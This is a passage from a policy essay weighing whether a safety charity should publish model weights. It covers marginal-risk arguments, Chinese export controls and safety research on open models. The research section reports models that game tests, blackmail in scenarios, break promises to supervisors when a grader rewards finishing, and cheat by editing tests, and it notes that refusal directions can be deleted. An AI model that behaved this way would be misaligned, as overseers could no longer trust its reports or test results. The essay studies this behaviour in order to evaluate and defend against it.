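| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Break-ins to simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but did not advance the frontier much. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

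The hacking training achieved very little. Most of the model's failures were general, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and the training did not fix them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off an alarm.

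#### How far to trust the result

Some of the study's limits make gpt-oss seem to add more than it did. Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival models as released. An attacker could have retrained the rivals too.

Other limits could mean that the study understated the risk. The training sets were fairly small and the supporting tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Wallace and colleagues compared only test scores, and acknowledged that a model could also add risk by being easier to run or retrain. That may matter here, because gpt-oss-120b is a small fraction of the size of Kimi K2.

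The comparison with o3 is also only partly reassuring, because a model weaker than o3 can still add danger if it is easier to misuse. An attacker using o3 had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and risked losing the account, and neither obstacle applied to gpt-oss. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models is a better measure of marginal risk, and gpt-oss did slightly better than those models in biology.

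OpenAI was also assessing its own product. SecureBio's tests and Epoch AI's figures for general ability provide some independent support. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 on its index, compared with 146 for the version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier and 147 for o3. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign in these figures that gpt-oss-120b was far ahead of its open rivals.

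Against the six steps, the study is strong on the threat, what other models could do and its own uncertainties. It barely covers existing defences, such as the checks companies make before selling genetic material, or how easily those defences could improve. The study supports the claim that gpt-oss added little ability, which in turn partly supports the claim that the model added little harm.

### If others will release anyway

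Developers often argue that withholding a model achieves nothing because somebody else will soon publish one just as good. The argument can be put as a rough formula:

extra harm = harm per month from misuse of the model × months until an equal open model appears

If an equal model is already public, the second term is zero and so is the product. A charity that published a model as good as Amazon's Ergo in December 2026 would have added almost nothing to general ability, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already better. Publishing one as good as Fable 5.2 instead would have made that level of ability public perhaps two to six months early, judging by past flagship releases.

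If a model is released a few months before an equally capable one, how much those months matter depends on the harm. Three more months of better fraud would be costly but limited. One successful biological attack in that time could kill people who would otherwise have lived, and the early release would still have done harm even though an equal model came out later.

*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability at all or only determines who can use it easily. Its example is GLM-5.3, which within months matched the skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits. R Street is right that withholding a model only delays the spread of its abilities, but in this case the delay was useful because it gave selected defenders a head start.

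The formula leaves out some effects of a release. Other developers learn from an open model, as NTIA observed, so it may shorten the wait for the next one. A new model may also have features that existing ones lack. If it runs on one computer, people who could never run Kimi K3 can use it. If it works well in Swahili, it gives a good tool to both teachers and fraudsters who had none before.

Keeping the weights private does not fully stop a model's abilities from spreading. The House committees found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from collecting American models' answers through networks of false accounts and training on them. If so, a charity that sells access to a closed model may be helping to produce the open models it then cites as a reason to publish its own weights. The committees want to punish this practice, so they have a motive to stress it, and Chinese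 developers clearly have considerable skill of their own.

The argument that somebody else will release a similar model anyway applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If somebody else will publish an equal model next month, the charity's release gives users only one extra month of access. A charity cannot reasonably dismiss the harm as inevitable and then take credit for all the good. It has a stronger case if it supplies something that others do not, such as its training data or a model for a neglected language.

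### Many small steps

Several developers can together add a great deal even when each adds very little. For example, on Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142 in May 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 146 in July, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored just over 146 in December. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 then scored 148 in January 2026, and its K2.6 scored 152 in April.

Each step in that series is smaller than four points. Each model's margin of error overlaps with the next one's, so every one of these developers could have argued that its model was not clearly better than what people could already download. But the total rise over eleven months was more than nine points, and the margins of the first and last models do not overlap. That rise is larger than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

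Wallace and colleagues saw this danger in their own method and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A series of releases could raise the risk from open models to a dangerous level without any single large increase. A developer that looks only at marginal risk compares its model with a baseline that it and its competitors keep raising.

An absolute limit avoids this problem. A charity could decide, for instance, never to publish a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, however many similar models were public. But once several strong Chinese models had crossed that limit, the charity would be giving up whatever good its model could do, and the public would be hardly any safer because the other models would still be available.

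That reply is convincing for a single charity whose model is behind the open frontier. It works less well as a general rule, because every developer near the frontier can make the same argument by pointing to the others. If five developers would each hold back provided the other four did, each could truthfully claim that its own restraint was pointless, even though an agreement between them could prevent harm that none could prevent alone. A charity that publishes first can weaken such an agreement by giving the rest a reason to follow.

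The reply is weakest for a charity whose model would be the best open one in the world. Releasing it would raise the baseline, and the charity couldn't justify the release by pointing to an equally capable model that was already open.

### Will China keep supplying open models?

The claim that others will release weights anyway currently depends on a handful of Chinese companies, some of which may stop for commercial reasons. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through a hosted service, although Alibaba published the weights of many smaller models. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, again without its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

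The House committees found that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money on their models and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees saw these terms as the start of a plan to make money from customers who had come to depend on free models. Ordinary financial pressure would also explain the terms. Either way, the best models might not stay free.

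The Chinese government has reasons to maintain the supply of open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open release helps offset China's shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers widely used models to design for. They expect a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

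President Xi Jinping called for more open source in a July 2026 speech that also asked for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims, although some observers took the call for open source as settled policy. Nine days before the speech, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

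On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the draft would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or other hosted services. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Companies had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October, and the public consultation ran until 15 November.

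The strictest rules ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on key national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Most general-purpose models could probably avoid this ban. But DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft rules also target the highest-ranked models, which determine how far open models lag.

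CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* reads the draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the milder view that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so. The first registrations favour this view. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, within about a week of the proposal, both companies obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. However, the source was a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, and the government could still refuse permission later.

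If Chinese releases stopped, the open models already published would remain, so the baseline would not fall. American developers might then raise it more slowly. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, so American developers can still publish them.

A charity therefore cannot assume that strong open models will keep being released. In December 2026 it could fairly cite Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence that releasing a weaker general-purpose model would add little. To argue the same about a stronger model, it would have to predict what Moonshot, DeepSeek and the Chinese commerce ministry will do next. If that prediction were wrong, there might be no other comparable open model for a year or more, and the charity's release would account for most of the harm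 and most of the good that followed.

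## What does safety research gain from released weights?

Published weights also let outsiders study a model without asking the developer, and in ways that a hosted service usually prevents. This benefit matters most to a charity whose mission is safe AI. Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards at MIT, often warns about the misuse of open models, but says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that they "enable a lot of safety research". How much a release adds to safety research depends on which research needs the weights, and on whether developers could provide the same access without publishing them.

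### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access developers can give outside testers into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Even white-box access can leave the weights on the developer's computers. Downloaded weights and fully open models give testers more access.

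| Access | What a researcher can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send text and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Everything inside the model |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on their own data, see how likely the model thought each word was, and view some internal activity | Most changes to the model's internals |
| White-box | Also read and change all the internal activity, and fine-tune by methods of their own design | The files themselves, and control over how long access lasts |
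| Open weights | All of that, in private and for as long as they keep the files | The data and steps that produced the model |
| Fully open | Also search the training data, or change it and train again | Only what they cannot afford to run |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester might send thousands of requests and never see it, but a grey-box tester can read the probability of that word from a single request.

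### Looking inside a model

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the activations can look for signs of things that don't appear in the model's output.

Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety check and still be dangerous. Its written reasoning may not reveal that it has recognised the test. Apollo Research is a safety organisation that tests models for deception. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Anthropic found unspoken test awareness in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for stated awareness.

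Outside researchers have studied the same problem in open models. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, could distinguish test prompts from real ones. They also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial to the model.

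*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) extends this approach to models of different sizes. At each layer, the researchers multiplied the activations for every word fragment by the probe's direction and averaged the results, which gave one score for the whole prompt. Comparing the scores across layers showed where the signal was strongest. Researchers can't do this through a chat interface, because it doesn't give them access to the activations.

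A probe can show that a model represents a difference, but not that the difference affects what the model does. To find out, researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour, a method called steering:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes steering experiments on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Steering the model towards sycophancy, or eagerness to please, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. Models fine-tuned to be sycophantic also appeared better at spotting tests. Evaluation awareness may therefore be a sign of sycophancy rather than scheming, and the two problems might need different remedies.

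### Checking a developer's method

When Anthropic assessed its closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it used steering to suppress their awareness of being tested and found that some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Outsiders cannot repeat this on Claude without Anthropic's help, but in early 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone.

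The details come from Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-written news summary, so they are less certain than the fact that the institute did the work. The team ran pairs of contrasting sentences through GLM-5 and used the difference in activations as the steering direction. Some pairs contrasted a test with real use, while others were controls unrelated to testing. In one control pair, a woman placed a book on the top shelf in one sentence and on the bottom shelf in the other.

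The book direction changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the test-awareness direction did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually produced blackmail, but with steering towards the top shelf the model never blackmailed and often wrote that it was being tested.

A control should have little effect. If an irrelevant direction changes behaviour this much, researchers cannot safely attribute the relevant direction's effect to test awareness. The team still thought that Anthropic's experiments had probably detected something real, and a result on GLM-5 does not prove that the same fault affects Claude. But the team did find a weakness in a method that a leading developer relies on when it vouches for its own models. This is probably the best recent example of how published weights help safety research.

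The institute also tests Anthropic's models by agreement, as it describes in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It needed no agreement with Z.ai, and anyone can check its result without one.

### Building a flawed model on purpose

To test a method for detecting flaws in models, researchers need a model with a flaw they already know about. They often create one by fine-tuning, and they call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

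Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to behave differently during tests in a harmless way. It added type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when its situation appeared to be a test, and left them out in ordinary use. Steering made the model act during a test as it did in ordinary use. Because the researchers had planted the habit themselves, they could tell that steering had worked.

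Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which allows simple versions of this research. The developer still decides what training data to accept and may reasonably refuse a request to make its model deceptive.

### Repeating a result

Charnock and colleagues point out that to repeat an earlier test, independent researchers need stable access to the same model, even after a newer one replaces it. OpenAI protected users by withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, but outsiders could then no longer run the faulty version to find out what had gone wrong. If its weights had been open, that version would have remained available to researchers and everyone else.

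Repeating work on an open model can also take very little effort. One reader of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, an online post about another steering experiment, reproduced its result on Alibaba's Qwen and shared the code in the comments. Claude wrote all the code and the reader checked it only briefly, so this is weak confirmation, but others can now check the code.

### What researchers can learn from text alone

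A good deal of safety research doesn't need weights, even when it studies an open-weight model. While reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. Nothing in the tests mentioned training, and Højmark and Newman had not tried to provoke such thoughts.

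In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developer wanted. The danger is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until its training ended.

Højmark and Newman found this by reading the model's reasoning, so a hosted service that showed all of it would have been enough. Published weights guarantee that researchers can see the reasoning, whereas the host of a closed model can hide it or show only a summary.

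Researchers cannot tell from the weights alone where the habit came from. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. They say researchers need to study such habits over the course of training, but the finished weights don't show how the model changed along the way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model's specific training data as undisclosed.

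Researchers can also run experiments by changing the text they give a model. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* does this with closed models, comparing their behaviour to examine why they cheat on tasks. Changing the text can even work better than steering, which changes a model's activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a specially trained model that produces a marker when a prompt looks like a test. Adding a line to its instructions saying that this was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while steering was less effective. The researchers still had to train the model before making this comparison.

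### Tracing behaviour to training data

Developers usually withhold training data. Ai2's OLMo models are among the main exceptions, and Ai2 also publishes versions of the models saved during training.

If OLMo confidently gives the wrong date for a battle, a researcher can search its training documents for the date and may find that hundreds of web pages repeat the mistake. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match the model's answer word for word. If GLM-5.3 made the same error, the researcher could only guess why.

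A match between a model's answer and a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the model might have given it anyway. A stronger test is to train the model again without such documents and compare the two versions. EleutherAI and its partners did this when they filtered text about biological threats out of their training data. This required control of the data from the start, which even a full set of published weights would not have given them.

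OLMo's weakness as research material is that it is small. The largest OLMo model that Ai2 had released by the end of 2025 had 32 billion weights, about 1 per cent of Kimi K3's total. Retraining is also expensive, so most researchers can retrain only small models. Casper complains that developers of larger open models report so little about how they made them that it is hard to connect their choices to later harm.

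### What Apollo learned inside OpenAI

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used both open models and models that have never been available to outsiders. They asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work, even when its users or developers want something else. Most of the team worked at Apollo and the rest at OpenAI.

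Graders usually reward what developers want, so a model that cares only about the grader looks the same as one that does what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues separated the two in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In these, the grader preferred one harmless coding style and another party, such as users, preferred the opposite.
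2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the style.

The measure is a simple difference:

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader dislikes it

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds so that styles the model used almost always or almost never would not distort the results. They taught the model the preferences through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

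The researchers first checked the method on open weights. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified all three on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it was less accurate for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. For one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi, it rose from 2 to 15.

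The main result came from four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. In conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, there was little change in which side the models took.

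They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

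The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty was to its advantage, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A tester who saw only the 9 per cent figure would have thought training had improved the model.

No outsider could have done this with the public version of o3, because the study required versions from the middle of training, before any safety training, and the ability to retrain them fully. An OpenAI researcher carried out most of the training. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the gpt-oss experiments, but the public has to trust Apollo and OpenAI about o3.

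Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run and used mostly short tasks. They also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found nothing in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was sound or the documents were poor. Outsiders could try the same experiment on OLMo's saved versions, but those models have probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3.

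### Whether results carry over

The lag of a few months between open and closed models is tolerable for much safety research, because a fault in one generation of models often persists in the next. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a release that let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

Differences in training are a bigger obstacle. Redwood trained gpt-oss and Kimi to cheat in similar ways, but the gap rose by 53 points in one and 13 in the other. Redwood had also noticed that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss. Results vary so much between these two open models that researchers can't assume a percentage measured on either applies to Claude or GPT.

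Methods and warnings from research on released models carry over to other models better than percentages do. The experiment with the book on the shelf gives every developer that uses steering a reason to check its controls, but Anthropic cannot use it to estimate how often Claude would resort to blackmail.

### Help for capability research and misuse

The access that lets a safety researcher examine a model also lets a competitor improve it. Someone who finds out why a model stops partway through long tasks can use the finding to build a more capable one, whatever the original purpose of the research.

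Safety research can also help people who want to remove safeguards. Researchers found that a single direction in a model's activations controls much of its refusal behaviour. Hobbyists now delete that direction from downloaded models and label the results "abliterated", a term Casper searches for to find models without safeguards.

Safety research done through gated access can still advance capabilities. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo points out that an outside examiner might save a developer a lot of money by spotting a faulty reward a few days early. But that benefit goes to one developer, and nobody receives a model whose safeguards they could remove.

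### Research without publication

Researchers could in principle run most of the activation experiments described above without public weights. Charnock and colleagues explain that a developer can offer white-box access through an interface, which lets researchers read and alter the model's activity while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A researcher who sees enough detail may still be able to work out parts of the model's design and, in extreme cases, recover weights.

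The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service funded by the US government, shows that an interface for remote experiments is practical. Researchers send it their experiments, and it runs them on large models that few universities could host. The service makes up for a shortage of hardware, but its models are open-weight, so it still depends on developers' decisions to release weights. A closed developer could build something similar for its own models.

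Closed developers have generally offered much less access. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give outside researchers free credits for sending text requests to their hosted models, but not access to the models' internals. Selected testers get early access, but often only briefly. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, a tester can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or investigate a strange result.

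For some large worst-case experiments, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and evidence rather than run tests themselves. It explains in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that few people outside the major laboratories have the necessary equipment and skill. That may be true, but reviewers can only find faults in the experiments that OpenAI chose to run. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a more independent arrangement in which outsiders choose their own methods.

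### When the developer chooses its examiners

Gated access tends to go to a few established groups. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 entries for assessments of new models since August 2024, 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Government institutes have agreements too; the UK institute works with Anthropic and has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A doctoral student with an unusual idea and no connections would struggle to get the same access, but can download GLM-5.3.

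An examiner that needs a developer's invitation also has a reason to avoid offending that developer. Apollo's record does not suggest that it has softened its findings. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. The o3 results were unflattering to OpenAI, whose own staff helped publish them. But outsiders see only the findings that a partnership releases, and the non-disclosure agreements that protect a developer's secrets could also keep an embarrassing result private.

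Apollo wants outside testers to have the same access as a developer's own staff, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary. It cites an earlier experiment on o3, in which the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers deleted its reasoning about being tested. Ordinary text access would not have let them edit that reasoning.

Apollo also wants outsiders to examine whole training runs, including the data and the developer's responses to warning signs. It argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for hidden scheming, and that others have little reason to trust them if they report finding none. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it plans to do this work itself, but the o3 study supports its main point that examining only the finished model can miss how it changed during training.

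Apollo admits that developers will not share their most valuable secrets with examiners who lack experience, and that examiners cannot gain that experience without access. It suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets are worth less to competitors.

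## When does open release serve a charity whose mission is safety?

A charity that exists to make AI safer should publish model weights only when doing so makes harm from AI less likely, or when the release does enough other good at little risk. People who accept this still disagree about particular releases because they expect different consequences.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, set out many of the long-term arguments. It dealt mainly with publishing source code and research, so some of its points apply only partly to weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined the release of weights directly. It concluded that open source had done more good than harm so far, but that developers should not publish some future models, at least at first.

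### The case for release

**Outside scrutiny finds flaws.** When a developer publishes weights, far more people can look for faults than it could employ. Seger and colleagues accept this, and think the extra scrutiny helps most with complex problems, since people sometimes discover what a model can do only months after its release. In 2023 they thought access to the largest models wouldn't help much, because techniques for looking inside models were too immature. The UK AI Security Institute's work on GLM-5 suggests this is no longer true.

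But finding a fault makes people safer only if somebody can fix it and the fix reaches users. A browser maker can often repair a security hole in days and send the repair out automatically. With a model, nobody may know which weights cause the fault, and people who run their own copies can ignore the new version. Some will want to, because a safety update often removes something the model could do. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who use an image generator to make nude art. CFG avoids the term "open source" for these models partly because community review doesn't protect them the way it protects ordinary software.

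A developer can also invite the public to look for faults in a hosted model. Seger and colleagues describe a trial in which OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for finding problems with ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions, but few went beyond what its own testers had noticed. That might mean the testers were thorough, or that outsiders who can only type requests find only the obvious problems. Scrutiny is therefore a good reason to publish a model if researchers need its weights and their findings will apply to other models.

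**Wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few firms.** Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who said when he helped found OpenAI that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". This argument gained force in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models. Afterwards, according to Lawfare, the defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". In an open letter in August, Microsoft (2026) and other signatories argued that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The signatories have commercial interests at stake, but nobody can take away copies that users already have.

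Having a copy of a model's weights gives people little say over what developers build next, because training a leading model takes money, hardware, data and staff that few organisations have. Seger and colleagues add that a release can strengthen the developer, because outsiders build tools around its model, and the developer can copy their improvements and hire people who already know the system. Bostrom thought that if everybody had the same algorithms, power would depend more on who owned the computing hardware, and so on existing wealth.

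Some supporters of openness also hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, because systems built from the same open code may all share a flaw. Systems fine-tuned from one set of weights may too.

People can benefit from a model without running it. Seger and colleagues imagine a system that discovers drugs but could also design poisons. A trusted laboratory could run it and make the medicines available to everyone who needs them. A charity's release protects users from losing access to the model, but it does much less to spread control over AI as a whole.

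**Defenders gain as well as attackers.** Seger and colleagues use a framework by the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge which side gains more from a publication. It asks:

- Could either side have got the knowledge anyway?
- Can each side understand and use it?
- How many more people will work on defences after publication?
- Does an effective fix exist?
- How easily does the fix reach everyone who needs it?

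Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders, because attackers might have found it anyway and programmers can fix it and distribute the fix in an update. Publishing a model that helps design a virus would probably help attackers, since making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than asking a model a question. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would favour attackers more as AI models became more capable.

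Hacking falls between these examples because defenders can use the same model as attackers but need time to fix vulnerabilities. A charity could give defenders gated access first and publish the weights later, so the benefit to defenders is a better argument for delayed release than for immediate release.

### The case against release

Nobody can undo a release, and Seger and colleagues point out that its effects extend beyond the published model. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private. A charity that publishes one model may therefore weaken other developers' safeguards in a way it cannot undo.

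Withholding a model can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient who would have had a better diagnosis. But a charity can later reverse a decision to withhold, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. That is a good reason to delay when the charity expects to learn more soon, but a weak one when the model could do little damage.

**Attackers need only one success.** Bostrom imagined a microorganism that was cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. The more independent groups that could make it, the less likely it was that all of them would refrain. If *n* groups each have a chance *q* of succeeding, and their attempts are independent, then:

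chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent with 10 groups and about 63 per cent with 1,000. A release can raise the total risk a great deal by increasing the number of capable groups, even if each will probably fail.

The calculation can also work in the defenders' favour. An attack usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA and stronger security for critical infrastructure, both of which make some steps harder. The argument about a single success is therefore most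 worrying for attacks that take few steps and that nobody outside the model's developer can stop.

**Publication speeds up competitors.** Bostrom worried that openness would let more developers stay close to the leader. If the leader needs six more months to make a powerful system controllable and rivals are a month behind, stopping to do that work means losing the lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. The same pressure would discourage a developer from using a safety method that made its system slower. Bostrom added that safety researchers already share most of their work, so more openness might speed up other AI research more than theirs.

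This argument is weaker for a charity that is well behind the leaders. Weights give rivals a working system, but they reveal less about how to build the next one than a full account of the training would. Seger and colleagues expected leading laboratories to make nearly all advances in capability, whatever outsiders did with open models. Bostrom himself expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and thought the short-term effects would mostly be good. The argument is much stronger for a charity that leads the field, especially if it publishes its training methods along with the weights.

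A charity can also be open without publishing weights. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals because it would let outsiders contribute to the safety work and supervise the plans.

### A break-even calculation

A simple formula helps to show how these arguments fit together. A charity should publish the weights, instead of offering gated access, if:

B > p × m × H

B is the extra benefit of publishing over gated access, p is the chance that someone will gravely misuse a model of this kind, and H is the harm that the misuse would do. The term m measures marginal risk as the share of that expected harm that would not occur without this release.

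**All the numbers in the examples below are invented.** They are in arbitrary points, and only show how the formula works.

If B is 10 points, p is 2 per cent and H is 5,000 points, the expected harm from misuse of such models is 2 per cent of 5,000, or 100 points. Publishing breaks even when this release is responsible for 10 of those 100 points, so the threshold for m is 10 per cent.

If the charity's model only matches existing open ones, m might be 5 per cent. The release would then add 5 points of expected harm for 10 points of benefit, and the charity should publish. If the model is the first of its kind, m might be 50 per cent. The release would add 50 points of harm for the same benefit, and the charity should keep the weights private.

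The answer depends heavily on p, which nobody can measure well because grave misuse is rare. If p were 0.2 per cent, the total expected harm would be only 10 points, and even the first model of its kind would be worth publishing. If p were 10 per cent, the threshold for m would fall to 2 per cent, and the charity should withhold even the model that matched existing ones. Two people who agree on how much a release adds can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one thinks a disaster is more likely.

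A charity that sets m low because similar models are already public should normally lower B too, since those models also provide most of the benefit. If B is 2 points instead of 10, the threshold is 2 per cent, so a model with an m of 5 per cent fails the test.

The formula covers misuse only. A charity that expects its release to intensify competition between developers should subtract that cost from B.

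### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

Suppose the charity doesn't know whether its model is ordinary or the first of its kind. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that m is 5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that m is 50 per cent. The average is 14 per cent, which is above the threshold. The charity should not publish yet, even though the model is probably ordinary, because the loss in the unlikely case is so large.

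Now suppose the charity can find out which case is true by waiting six months while offering gated access. If it later publishes, the delay reduces the benefit by 2 points.

| Choice | Net result if m is 5% (80% likely) | Net result if m is 50% (20% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +5 | −40 | −4 |
| Offer only gated access, permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if m is 5% | +3 | 0 | +2.4 |

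Waiting can be the best choice even when the model passes the test today. If the charity is 90 per cent sure that the model is ordinary, the average m is 9.5 per cent. Publishing now would gain 0.5 points on average, while waiting would gain 2.7. The charity should publish immediately only if the delay would lose more than about 4.4 of the 10 points.

Waiting benefits the charity only through what it learns. It could use the time to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or to watch how people with gated access try to misuse it. Meanwhile, another developer might publish an equal model, which would lower both m and B, or defenders might repair the weaknesses the model can find, which would lower p. Waiting without a plan to learn anything just loses 2 points, so a charity that waits should set a date for the decision and write down what evidence would settle it.

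Multiplying the average p by the average m understates the danger if p and m rise together, as they probably do when a model is more capable than expected. It is better to work out each case separately, as the table does for m.

### Four kinds of release

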